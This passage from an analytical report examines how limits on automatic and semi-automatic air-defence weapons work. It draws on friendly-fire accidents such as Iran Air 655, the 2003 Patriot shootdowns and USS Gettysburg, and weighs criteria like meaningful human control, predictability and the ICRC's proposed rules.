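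Turning orders into settings can also introduce mistakes. Rules of engagement often refer to "hostile intent", which no sensor measures. Someone has to convert it into a speed, height and heading, and a poor conversion can produce an unlawful shot even if the order and the software are sound. A navy can reduce this risk by having a second officer compare the settings with the order, and by logging who changed the settings.

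### Quick to adapt and easy to revoke

Supporters of national policy argue that it can keep up with technology in a way that treaties cannot. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the June memorandum gives the directive its first fixed revision cycle, a yearly review. Such a review could tighten a definition soon after a new kind of weapon exposed a gap in it. Negotiators needed 16 years and the consent of many governments to strengthen the mine rules agreed in 1980.

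National policy can be revised quickly, but the Pentagon took just over ten years to revise its first directive on autonomous weapons and seems to have missed the deadline for the next revision. An official who can add a safeguard in a week can also remove one that fast, probably under pressure from a war or an ambitious programme. States can leave treaties too, as the withdrawals from the mine ban showed, but that ban requires at least six months' notice, while a minister can revoke a policy without notifying other countries.

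A national law falls somewhere between the two. Since the defence act for 2024, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so it can still revoke the directive but not secretly. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act of June 2026 would go further, Liang reports, by writing the directive's review process into law. It would also require a means of stopping each weapon, a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, and records of how it selected its targets. The House committee's version mostly leaves the details to the Pentagon. Congress could revise such legal limits in the defence act it passes nearly every year, but a defence secretary could not repeal them alone.

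ARI, an American advocacy group, proposes a law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before a weapon fires autonomously with lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. The exemption is necessary because a Phalanx crew facing a fast missile may have only six seconds between lock-on and the first shot. For a sentry gun, five seconds would be a very low minimum when the intruder has been visible for several minutes. A law could instead set a different minimum for each type of weapon, or require human approval whenever the crew has time to give it.

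Even a strong American law would bind only the United States. Chinese officers could not rely on it in a crisis at sea unless they could verify that American ships were following it, and American officers have even less reason to rely on a Chinese diplomatic paper. Each side might therefore keep its guns in automatic mode, expecting the other to do the same.

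## What do the accidents show about whether the limits work?

In four of the eight accidents below, people decided to fire at the wrong target. In two, the weapon fired at the wrong target by itself, and in one a part broke. In the remaining accident, a gun failed to fire at incoming missiles because it was not switched on.

| Year | Accident | Deaths | What released the fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
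| 1987 | Iraqi missiles hit USS Stark | 37 | Nothing, because the ship's Phalanx was in standby |
| 1988 | USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 | 290 | The captain's order |
| 1991 | USS Jarrett's Phalanx hit USS Missouri | None | The gun, in automatic mode |
| 1996 | The Japanese destroyer Yuugiri shot down an American A-6 | None | An officer's order |
| 2003 | A Patriot shot down a British Tornado | 2 | The crew, relying on the computer's classification |
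| 2003 | A Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 | 1 | The computer, after an officer told crews to get ready |
| 2007 | A South African anti-aircraft gun hit its own side | 9 | A mechanical fault |
| 2024 | USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 | None | The captain's order |

The accidents don't show that automatic fire is safer than human approval, because armed forces don't publish how often they use each. The cases are more useful as evidence of how particular limits fail.

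### USS Stark and Iran Air 655

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun could have fired at the missiles automatically, but it was in standby. The Navy's inquiry blamed the captain and his officers for not readying the ship's defences. Standby keeps the gun from firing on friendly aircraft, but it leaves the ship exposed if the crew misjudges a threat.

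After the attack on the Stark, the Navy gave commanders in the Gulf revised rules of engagement. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), commanders no longer had to wait for someone to shoot at them and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. The change was reasonable, but it also made it easier to shoot at something harmless.

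On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran used for both civilian and military flights. The airliner was climbing normally towards Dubai inside its assigned airway, about 3.4 nautical miles from the centre line. Two missiles from the cruiser hit it seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected it, and all 290 people aboard died.

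Aegis had detected and tracked the airliner and queried its transponder automatically. The crew had also entered a rule that would label tracks "assumed enemy" if they were above 55,000 feet and moving at 1,150 knots or more, but the airliner was at about 13,000 feet and 385 knots. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on. So none of the ship's settings for automatic fire caused the loss.

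The first suspicious label came from the task force's internal directives, which required crews to identify all tracks originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". General George Crist, the head of Central Command, said after the accident that he would have this guidance corrected.

An operator then identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. He had selected it on his screen and requested its transponder code, but his equipment received replies only from a set range, which didn't move with the aircraft. He had to adjust the range by hand and left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. According to the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry, the equipment had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The Aegis computer recorded only the airliner's own code, which was of a type that both civilian and military aircraft use.

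When the airliner was less than 15 nautical miles away, the sailor relaying information about air tracks began to report that it was descending, although his console showed it climbing. Three others on watch supported his account, though perhaps not independently, and the officer advising the captain on air threats passed on the report without checking his own console. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of one explanation unconsciously distorts new information to fit it.

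Human approval should have prevented the shot, but the captain had only about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. He did show some restraint, waiting until the aircraft was about ten miles away although he had permission to fire at 20 miles if it ignored warnings. The radio warnings also failed. The pilot was probably busy with air traffic control and not monitoring the distress frequency, and the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were for.

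Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. This is the best evidence in the eight cases that adding people to a decision can make it worse. But the design of the displays contributed to the mistake, because the large screens the captain used did not show altitude directly.

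Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Crist thought the mistaken report that the aircraft was descending might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching and not answering. If Crowe was right, better displays might not have saved the airliner, and the bigger problem was rules that allowed a ship to fire at an unidentified aircraft. Fogarty recommended leaving those rules unchanged.

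The inquiry's account of the airliner's flight is convincing because it comes from the ship's data tapes and agrees with evidence from another warship, USS Sides. Its judgement of who was to blame deserves more caution, because the American military was investigating itself, without the airliner's flight recorder. Crowe assigned Iran the principal responsibility, although the inquiry recorded that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle.

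Fogarty proposed showing altitude on the large screens, making the transponder equipment follow the selected track, and training crews against drones that imitate airliners. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, and that no officer or sailor would face disciplinary action.

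### The Jarrett, the Yuugiri and the South African gun

In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack off Kuwait, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, clouds of metal-coated strips that confuse radar. The Phalanx on the nearby USS Jarrett was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. A few rounds hit the Missouri, but no one was seriously hurt. The gun's target profile should have excluded chaff because it slows quickly in the air, and the brief public accounts don't explain why it didn't. The gun's blocked sectors didn't protect the Missouri because they don't cover a nearby ship whose position keeps changing.

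In the 1996 case, the gun was under manual control. An American A-6 was towing a target for the Yuugiri to practise on, and the ship's Phalanx shot down the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that the officer in charge gave the order to fire too early, while the A-6 was still within the gun's engagement area. His approval was meant to keep the aircraft safe, but because the gun tracked and aimed automatically, he also needed to know what it was aiming at.

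The South African accident happened during an exercise at Lohatlha in October 2007. A twin-barrelled 35-millimetre gun swung round while firing and hit soldiers at neighbouring guns, killing nine and injuring more than a dozen. Some early reports blamed the gun's computer, but the official inquiry blamed a sheared pin in the mechanism that turns the gun. A better target profile could not have prevented this. The relevant limits were physical, such as stops that keep the barrels pointing in a safe direction and enough distance between the guns.

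### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission in the Iraq war. An American Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery shot it down, killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

The system classified the jet automatically, but the official accounts say the crew decided to fire. Central Command concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and acted in "perceived self-defense", and it found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

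The jet's IFF transponder should have identified it as friendly, but a power failure had apparently disabled both the transponder and the cockpit light that should have warned of the fault, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The airmen began their descent from 23,000 feet believing that batteries on the ground could recognise them. The target profile should have been the next safeguard. According to The Cove, the software analysed speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, among other things, but its criteria for a missile were broad enough to include the jet.

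A headquarters with a wider view of the airspace might also have caught the mistake. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was operating in "autonomous mode", which here means that it was working apart from its headquarters, not that the computer could fire by itself. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived. The Defense Science Board found that this isolation was a wider problem and that a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone".

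The crew's last safeguard was to delay firing. The Ministry of Defence judged that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile, and the crew had been trained to fire early. The Cove puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes.

The British inquiry found several contributory factors and no single cause. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that these included the failed transponder, the wide missile criteria and rules of engagement that were "not sufficiently robust". Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003*, an entry in a database that users can edit, lists eight factors, including the battery's IFF procedures and the routing of aircraft. The British and American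 findings are compatible, because a crew can follow procedures correctly even when the procedures are flawed.

### The American F/A-18

Commanders ordered Patriot launchers into standby after the loss of the Tornado. On 2 April a battery reported what seemed to be an Iraqi missile, and the officer directing the battalion's defences told crews to bring their launchers back to "ready". According to Hawley, the officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the computers were still in automatic mode. A Patriot missile killed the pilot of an F/A-18 returning to its carrier.

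This is the clearest case of automatic fire killing someone. Standby was meant to guarantee that a human decided whether to fire, but in that mode an instruction to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire. A separate "fire" command would have been safer.

Accounts differ on what the computer was tracking. According to Central Command, as summarised by a press report in the AI Incident Database, both the battery and the air defence coordination centre mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says that radar interference had created a track where there was no object, and that the Patriot missile flew towards that false track, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

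Better rules for telling jets from missiles might have saved the pilot in the first version, but in the second the computer had never classified his jet. Hawley, who studied the accidents for the Army, gives the more detailed account, but the Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because, in his view, the board was judging with hindsight and the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) gives his view some support. According to the briefing, Patriot control officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they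 needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

Britain began installing a new IFF system in all its Tornados. The US Army increased oversight of decisions to fire and added incidents like those of 2003 to its training. But Hawley found in 2017 that training was not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

### USS Gettysburg and the cases since

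Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet whose crew had just ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind another. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

The captain of USS Gettysburg decided to fire after his crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how several safeguards had failed together. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system wasn't working properly, and the sailors on watch didn't know. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. The cruiser had reduced its radar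 coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so anything still flying towards the ships was likely to look hostile, and a missing IFF reply would seem to confirm it. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that day's air strikes.

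Someone in the air called, "Stop shooting at us." The watch officer responsible for the group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles were launched within about a minute of each other, so even a quick order might have prevented only the second shot.

The investigators called the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent" and said that people at several levels could have prevented it. Their verdict was much harsher than the 1988 verdict on the captain of the Vincennes, who had also acted on bad information from his crew. One difference is that the investigators thought the Gettysburg's captain could have understood and reduced the weaknesses in his equipment and crew beforehand. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025.

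U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion in the group. This summary omits the equipment faults. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF fault also affected other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. But it blacked out many of the report's conclusions, so outsiders can't check whether these measures address them.

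Denmark's military has also had to revise its account of an incident on 28 September 2025, when soldiers protecting Ukrainian pilots fired at what they believed was a drone. The military first said they fired about ten minutes after an airliner had passed overhead. Witnesses disputed the timing, and the defence minister ordered a new report. According to Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*, a Romanian article based on news agency reports, the military now accepts that the soldiers fired earlier and that the airliner, at 2,800 metres, may have been passing at the time. This doesn't establish that the soldiers aimed at the airliner. The article doesn't name the weapon, but a reliable record of when they fired each shot would have settled at least the timing.

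The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 may have little to do with ground-based defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet. It is also unknown why an American F-16 went down over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The next day, IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026) reported that investigators were considering friendly fire, enemy fire and mechanical failure.

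### How rare errors produce frequent false alarms

The share of false alarms, almost a third in the earlier Patriot example, changes with the circumstances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine enemy missiles and 10,000 friendly tracks pass a battery's radar. The software recognises all nine missiles but wrongly labels one friendly track in 2,000 as hostile. That gives five false labels, and the share of hostile labels that are wrong is

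5 / (5 + 9) = 5/14 ≈ 36%

Changing one condition at a time gives very different results:

| Circumstances | Missiles labelled hostile | Friendly tracks labelled hostile | Share of labels that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 9 | 5 | 36% |
| Ten times as many missiles | 90 | 5 | 5% |
| One-tenth of the error rate | 9 | 0.5 on average | 5% |
| No attack | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| A person catches four in five false labels | 9 | 1 | 10% |

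A crew can therefore be right to trust software during a heavy attack that they should doubt on a quiet day. This supports changing the mode as the threat changes, but crews may not know how heavy an attack will be until it has begun.

The last row assumes that the operator has information the computer lacks, such as a flight schedule or a call from the pilot. An operator who looks only at the speed and heading that misled the computer will probably make the same mistake, and the share stays near 36%. An operator can also dismiss one of the nine real missiles as a false alarm, and that missile may then get through.

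Errors also aren't spread evenly among aircraft. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 friendly tracks are aircraft with broken transponders, and all five false labels fall on them. Each of the 50 then has a one in ten chance of being labelled hostile, 200 times the average for all friendly tracks. The Tornado's crew had no way of knowing that their aircraft was in this group.

### Why passive supervision fails

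In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right time when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who worked on the study that followed, thinks it is unrealistic to expect such vigilance from people who only monitor a machine.

Attention fades when nothing unusual happens for hours, and if the machine has been right every time, checking it starts to seem pointless. When something goes wrong, a supervisor who hasn't been following each step notices it later than someone doing the work by hand, and must first work out what is going on. The skills needed to take over also weaken, because the machine does the routine work that would have given the operator practice. Simulators help, but it is difficult to train operators for the extreme situations where they are needed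 most.

Automation bias fits the Tornado case well but not the Vincennes, where the computer was right and the officers believed their colleagues instead. In both cases the aircraft was confidently misidentified early on, and the people who could have questioned this had little time and other worries. Telling crews to trust the computer less might have helped in the Tornado case but could have made the mistake on the Vincennes more likely.

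Bode and Watts conclude more broadly that air defences have left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They call human control "meaningless" because the system works too fast for operators to deliberate, and because each new automated function has left them with less to decide. They argue that armed forces have come to treat this reduced role as normal without openly debating it.

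The catalogue of 28 systems gives a qualitative description of each system's automated and autonomous features. The rest of the evidence is a close study of how people and machines interacted in four sets of failures: Iran Air 655, the Patriot accidents, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020.

The catalogue is good evidence that automation is widespread, but the study doesn't compare the accidents with similar engagements in which operators caught the machine's mistake. The four failures also had different causes. Iran's investigators blamed the 2020 accident largely on a crew that had not realigned its radar after moving the launcher, and on failed communication with its command centre. The study's conclusion about impossible roles is persuasive for a crew with a minute to question how a computer has labelled a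 target, but less so for one with ten minutes and a clear camera picture.

### Successes, human mistakes and better training

Defenders of these weapons reply that most engagements succeed. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a "substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Board counted eight of these engagements as certain successes and one as probable. A fair judgement has to consider the people those missiles might have killed as well as the three airmen.

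People also make mistakes when they have little automation. In the same war, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery he mistook for an enemy missile system. Removing automatic modes would not have prevented that, and it would leave crews less able to stop a large attack. Hawley accepts that operators facing many ballistic missiles at once need a high degree of automation, and that trusting it too little can also be dangerous.

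He wants armies to use automation "prudently", with crews learning from experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. He says training should use hard and ambiguous cases instead of set drills, and developers should keep revising a system as they learn how soldiers use it. He cites aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines as organisations that stay alert to small errors, but adds that several such organisations had to build separate cultures that often put them at odds with their parent services.

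Better design can remove some errors more reliably than training can. For example, an operator who can see that an aircraft is climbing doesn't have to rely on a colleague's shouted report. But fixing one fault doesn't rule out another in the same function. In 1988 a crew mistook an airliner for a fighter, partly because of an identification reply from a different aircraft. In 2024 faulty identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment contributed to another crew mistaking a fighter for a missile. Although the equipment and the faults were different, both crews acted on a false identification they hadn't checked properly.

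### The missing error rate

The most useful figure for choosing between automatic and semi-automatic fire would be the share of engagements that are mistaken in each mode under similar conditions, but no armed force publishes it.

Patriot's record in 2003 comes closest to answering this, but the answer depends on what one counts. A U.S. Army Research Laboratory report says that 18% of engagements were friendly fire, which matches Hawley's count of two in 11. The coalition flew 41,000 flights, so two losses are one in 20,500. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how often a decision to fire was wrong, and the second measures how dangerous the batteries were to friendly aircraft.

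The first figure is also very uncertain because it rests on so few cases. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, two errors in 11 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52% for the true rate. The count also leaves out correct decisions not to fire. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Central Command said that crews did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land. Nobody has published how many times an operator stopped a mistaken engagement of a friendly aircraft.

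Near misses are even harder to count. Hawley heard of several from the 1991 Gulf War, but only as anecdotes. An unnamed American official quoted by IBTimes UK said that incidents close to friendly fire were common in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. If the Gettysburg's first missile had also missed, the public would probably not have learned that the ship fired at a second jet.

Commanders tend to choose automatic mode when many missiles are coming, and in such attacks a larger share of the tracks labelled hostile really are hostile. Even complete records could therefore show a lower error rate for automatic fire simply because of when crews use it. A fair comparison would need engagements with similar numbers of missiles, friendly aircraft and working transponders, and a log of the firing mode for each shot.

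## By what criteria are the limits judged acceptable?

Without published error rates, outsiders can't judge the limits by results alone. Lawyers, campaigners and the ICRC have proposed other tests. Most concern how the weapon behaves, or how much the people in charge know and can do. One compares the harm the weapon causes with the harm a human crew would cause, and another rules out some killings by machine, no matter how few mistakes the machine makes.

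### Meaningful human control

In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36, a British organisation that shares its name with the treaty article on legal reviews, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. It argued that the people who plan and launch an attack need to know what is in the target area, what the weapon will do there, why the system has proposed a particular object as a target and what the mission is for. It also argued that an operator must start the attack with a positive action and that the people responsible must answer for the outcome. The British government had promised that people would always control its weapons, but Article 36 argued that setting some limits on a mission beforehand was not enough to keep that promise.

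The organisation objected that British doctrine gave no guidance on how narrow a target profile had to be, or how tightly a crew had to control where and how long the sensor operated. It expected human control to shrink gradually without such guidance, but it did not ask Britain to give up its ship-mounted anti-missile guns.

Article 36 (2016) later derived the test from two premises. The first is that a machine should not apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding why, is not really in control. Control therefore depends on predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information, timely human judgement, and accountability. In any given environment, a larger area or longer period of operation reduces control, because the user knows less about what the weapon will encounter. But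 a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land.

The test applies to each attack, which may include several shots at several targets. A captain who selects automatic mode as ten missiles clear the horizon has plausibly made a judgement about one attack. A week in automatic mode in a busy strait is hard to describe as one attack. Article 36 fears that autonomy will encourage armed forces to define "attack" so broadly that a judgement about one means very little. It gives the example of a weapon that strikes a group of fighting vehicles. The more widely the vehicles are spread, the less the commander knows about what is around them, and the law doesn't specify how much the commander must know.

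The "meaningful human control" test doesn't specify how much control is enough. The advocacy group Article 36 replies that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague, and that it meant the phrase to open a negotiation. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) say the phrase has a "constructive ambiguity" that helps states talk to each other, but think it needs more precise content. The ambiguity may well help diplomats, but it doesn't help a ship's captain decide whether a gun can stay in automatic mode for a four-hour watch.

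### Predictability and reliability

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which draws on a meeting with robotics experts, distinguishes reliability from predictability, which people often confuse. Reliability measures how often a system fails, while predictability means knowing what it will do in particular circumstances. In a narrow sense, that is knowledge of the process by which the system works, and in a broad sense, knowledge of the outcome.

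A landmine can be very reliable, because it always explodes under a certain weight, and it is easy to understand how it works. But the soldier who lays it doesn't know who will step on it or when, so the outcome is unpredictable. The same is true of a sentry gun that fires at every person who enters a zone. A better sensor would make the gun more reliable, but its owner still wouldn't know who was going to enter.

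Predictability in the broad sense also depends on the weapon's surroundings. A Phalanx applies the same rules to radar tracks in mid-ocean and in the Strait of Hormuz, but its crew can foresee the results much better in mid-ocean. Certifying a gun as "predictable" therefore makes little sense without naming its settings and where it will be used.

The ICRC regards live supervision, with the ability to intervene, as only a minimum requirement, because operators may still trust the machine too much or feel that it has taken over their moral responsibility. Among other things, it suggests designing weapons to always alert the operator and leave enough time for a person to intervene before they attack. This would suit a sentry gun, but a ship's gun would sometimes have to hold fire until it was too late.

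Predictability can also help the enemy. An enemy who learns the minimum speed in a gun's target profile can send a drone that flies just below it, or imitate a missile to make the gun waste ammunition. A navy therefore has a reason to keep the settings secret from outsiders, though it wants its own crews to be able to predict what the gun will do.

### What the ICRC would prohibit and what it would restrict

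Based on these concerns, the ICRC (2021) proposed that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under a combination of limits on their targets, on the duration, area and scale of their use, and on the situations in which armed forces use them. People would also have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. Paul Scharre told Defense One (2021) that the approach was nuanced and would probably influence many states.

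The prohibition on unpredictable weapons covers how an armed force uses a weapon as well as its design. An Aegis ship could therefore comply with the prohibition or violate it, depending on whether its crew understood how that day's doctrine statements would combine. The prohibition on targeting people is easier to apply because it depends on the target profile rather than an estimate of what might happen.

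In 2021 the ICRC mentioned limiting targets to those that are military by nature, but only as an example of a possible limit. The ICRC (2026) now recommends writing that restriction into a treaty. It would not affect a gun that fires only at missiles, but it would greatly affect one that fires automatically at small drones, since many of these are commercial models that become military only when soldiers use them.

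### Less harm than a human crew

Supporters of a comparative test would accept automatic fire if it caused less harm than a human crew would in the same situation. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020), a law article on weapons that learn from data, argues that human control may become unnecessary for obeying the law, or even make it harder. It rejects the idea that more control is always better and proposes preventive safeguards instead. The Vincennes incident gives the argument some support, because the ship's computer had the right data and the crew misread it.

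The comparison has to include the people who die when a missile gets through. Suppose that an attack occurs during a watch with probability q, and that a missile that gets through kills 20 sailors. Automatic mode lets 20% of attacks through, and human approval lets 50% through. Automatic mode also shoots down an airliner with 150 people aboard once in 10,000 watches, and a crew that approves each shot does so once in 50,000. The expected deaths per watch are

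Automatic mode: (q × 0.2 × 20) + (150 / 10,000) = 4q + 0.015

Human approval: (q × 0.5 × 20) + (150 / 50,000) = 10q + 0.003

Automatic mode causes fewer deaths if q is above 0.002, or one attack in 500 watches. If attacks are rarer, human approval does. These numbers are invented, but they show that the result of the comparative test depends on the threat, so the test can't approve or reject a mode once and for all.

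The calculation also treats a sailor's death and a passenger's death as equally bad. Someone who thinks a navy should accept more risk to its own sailors than it imposes on civilians could count each passenger's death twice. Automatic mode would then be better only if attacks came more than once in 250 watches.

A more practical difficulty is choosing which human crew to compare the machine with. A gun may do better than tired soldiers with poor displays but worse than a rested crew with good ones. An army that has neglected its training shouldn't be able to justify automation by comparing the gun with its own poorly trained crews. A gun that does better than people may also still break the law. If guards wrongly shoot four people a year at a border and an automatic gun wrongly shoots three, the gun is an improvement, but the army still has no right to shoot those three.

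Deaths per engagement also do not measure wider dangers. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) argues that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestrained autonomy outweigh its military benefits. For example, if two hostile fleets leave their weapons in automatic mode, one mistaken shot could start an exchange of fire that neither government wanted.

### Should a machine decide to kill a person?

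Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots and the concept of meaningful human control* (2016) argues that nobody should decide to use force without taking care and recognising what a human life is worth. A machine can match a person to a target profile, but it doesn't understand what it would mean for that person to die. On this view, an automatic sentry gun wrongs the people it kills even if they are all lawful targets.

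Heyns (2017), a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argues that the rights to life and dignity would forbid full autonomy in the use of force even if weapons were clearly better than people at choosing targets and could save many lives. This objection doesn't depend on how many mistakes the machine makes, so better sensors can't resolve it.

That also makes it hard to accept. If human control led to more deaths, the additional victims could reasonably ask whose dignity it had protected. Soldiers also kill people without considering them individually, as when gunners shell a position they can't see. Heyns's side can reply that the gunners could have refused to fire, and that somebody considered the position before they fired. The reply is more persuasive for a sentry gun than for artillery, because a guard could look at the intruder for several minutes before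 deciding whether to fire.

Supporters of missile defences reply that the objection doesn't apply to these weapons, because the missiles they target carry no people. Some campaigners largely agree. Bode and Watts report that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots regarded Iron Dome and the Phalanx as unproblematic, partly because they target munitions rather than people.

The reply holds for missiles, but many of these defences can also shoot at aircraft with people aboard. In a note, the ICRC (2021) quotes Boulanin and colleagues, who thought the ethical concerns could extend to inhabited targets such as military aircraft, vehicles and buildings. The reply therefore fails for a Patriot that an army has set to fire automatically at piloted jets. If a Patriot mistakes an airliner for a missile, the complaint is instead that the weapon was not predictable enough, because nobody has asked a machine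 to decide whether the passengers should die.

### Can a crew exercise control in five seconds?

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control over a particular use of force. The operator must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation well enough, and be able to question the machine's choice. The operator should also be able to abort. They give more weight to the interaction between operator and machine at the moment of use than to limits on the weapon or its surroundings.

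Suppose a crew has five seconds between an alert and the last useful moment to fire. The operator can meet the first condition before the watch begins, through training. He can also meet much of the second before the alert if he has been following the traffic and knows which aircraft are due back. But he can't question the machine's choice until the machine has made it. If he takes two seconds to notice the alert and read the label, and one second to press a button, he has two seconds left to check whether the label is wrong. Bode and Watts suggest checking the machine's recommendation against a separate source, such as other intelligence. Two seconds might be enough to glance at a light that shows whether a friendly aircraft is in that sector, but not to call anyone. Bode and Watts also point out that at this speed the operator in practice has only a brief veto, even when the rules require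 approval for each shot.

A defence with a five-second window therefore can't fully meet the third condition, except perhaps where designers have reduced the check to a single glance. More time doesn't guarantee success, since the crew of the Vincennes had more than three minutes and still mistook an airliner for a fighter.

The alternative is to scrutinise the machine before switching it on, when the crew can do so calmly. A ship's crew could take a week of recorded air traffic from the area, run it through the settings they plan to use, and see whether any of it would have drawn fire. If an air ambulance would have, they can change the settings or keep the gun under manual control. *Increasing complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why older defences suit this kind of judgement. Users know roughly where the force will fall, stay close enough to notice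 changes, and can understand what might trigger a simple target profile.

How well judgement before activation can replace a last-minute check depends on how much an operator could still learn at the last minute. If an object is flying just above the waves towards a warship at 900 metres a second, almost nothing he could learn in the final five seconds would be a reason to spare it. If an aircraft isn't answering IFF signals, a call from the pilot could be a reason to hold fire. When a person approaches a fence, most of the important information comes late, because he may stop, drop his rifle or raise his hands. Judgement before activation can therefore replace the third condition for a narrow missile profile in a nearly empty sky. It can't replace it for people, and is a poor substitute wherever aircraft with faulty transponders are likely.

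Bode and Watts would probably dispute even the first of these conclusions, because air defences already had strict limits when the accidents they studied occurred. But those accidents involved aircraft, and most happened in busy airspace, so they are weaker evidence against a gun that can fire only at something fast, low and heading for the ship.

### The tests applied to four weapons

In the table below, the ship's gun is in automatic mode in mid-ocean and fires only at missiles. The base gun automatically fires self-destructing rounds at mortar shells. The sentry gun fires at anyone who enters its zone. After an operator marks a pickup truck with a machine gun on the back, the drone loses its link and carries on without it.

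| Test | Ship's gun at sea | Base gun over a town | Border sentry gun | Drone after a lost link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaningful human control | Probably passes for a short period | Passes if the commander knows what will be in the air | Fails | Passes for seconds, fails for a long flight |
| Predictability | Passes | Good for targets, less so for falling rounds | Fails, because nobody knows who will enter | Good while the truck stays in view, then poor |
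| ICRC's proposed rules | Restrict | Restrict, and the town counts against it | Prohibit | Outside the rules unless software picks a new target |
| Less harm than a crew | Passes against fast missiles | Depends on where the shells would land | Probably fails, because guards have time to look | Depends on where the drone would otherwise crash |
| Ethical objection | Does not apply | Does not apply to the shells | Applies fully | Applies if software picks the people it kills |
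| Bode and Watts's conditions | Fails the third if time is short | Fails the third in automatic mode | Fails at least the third | Fails the second and third as time passes |

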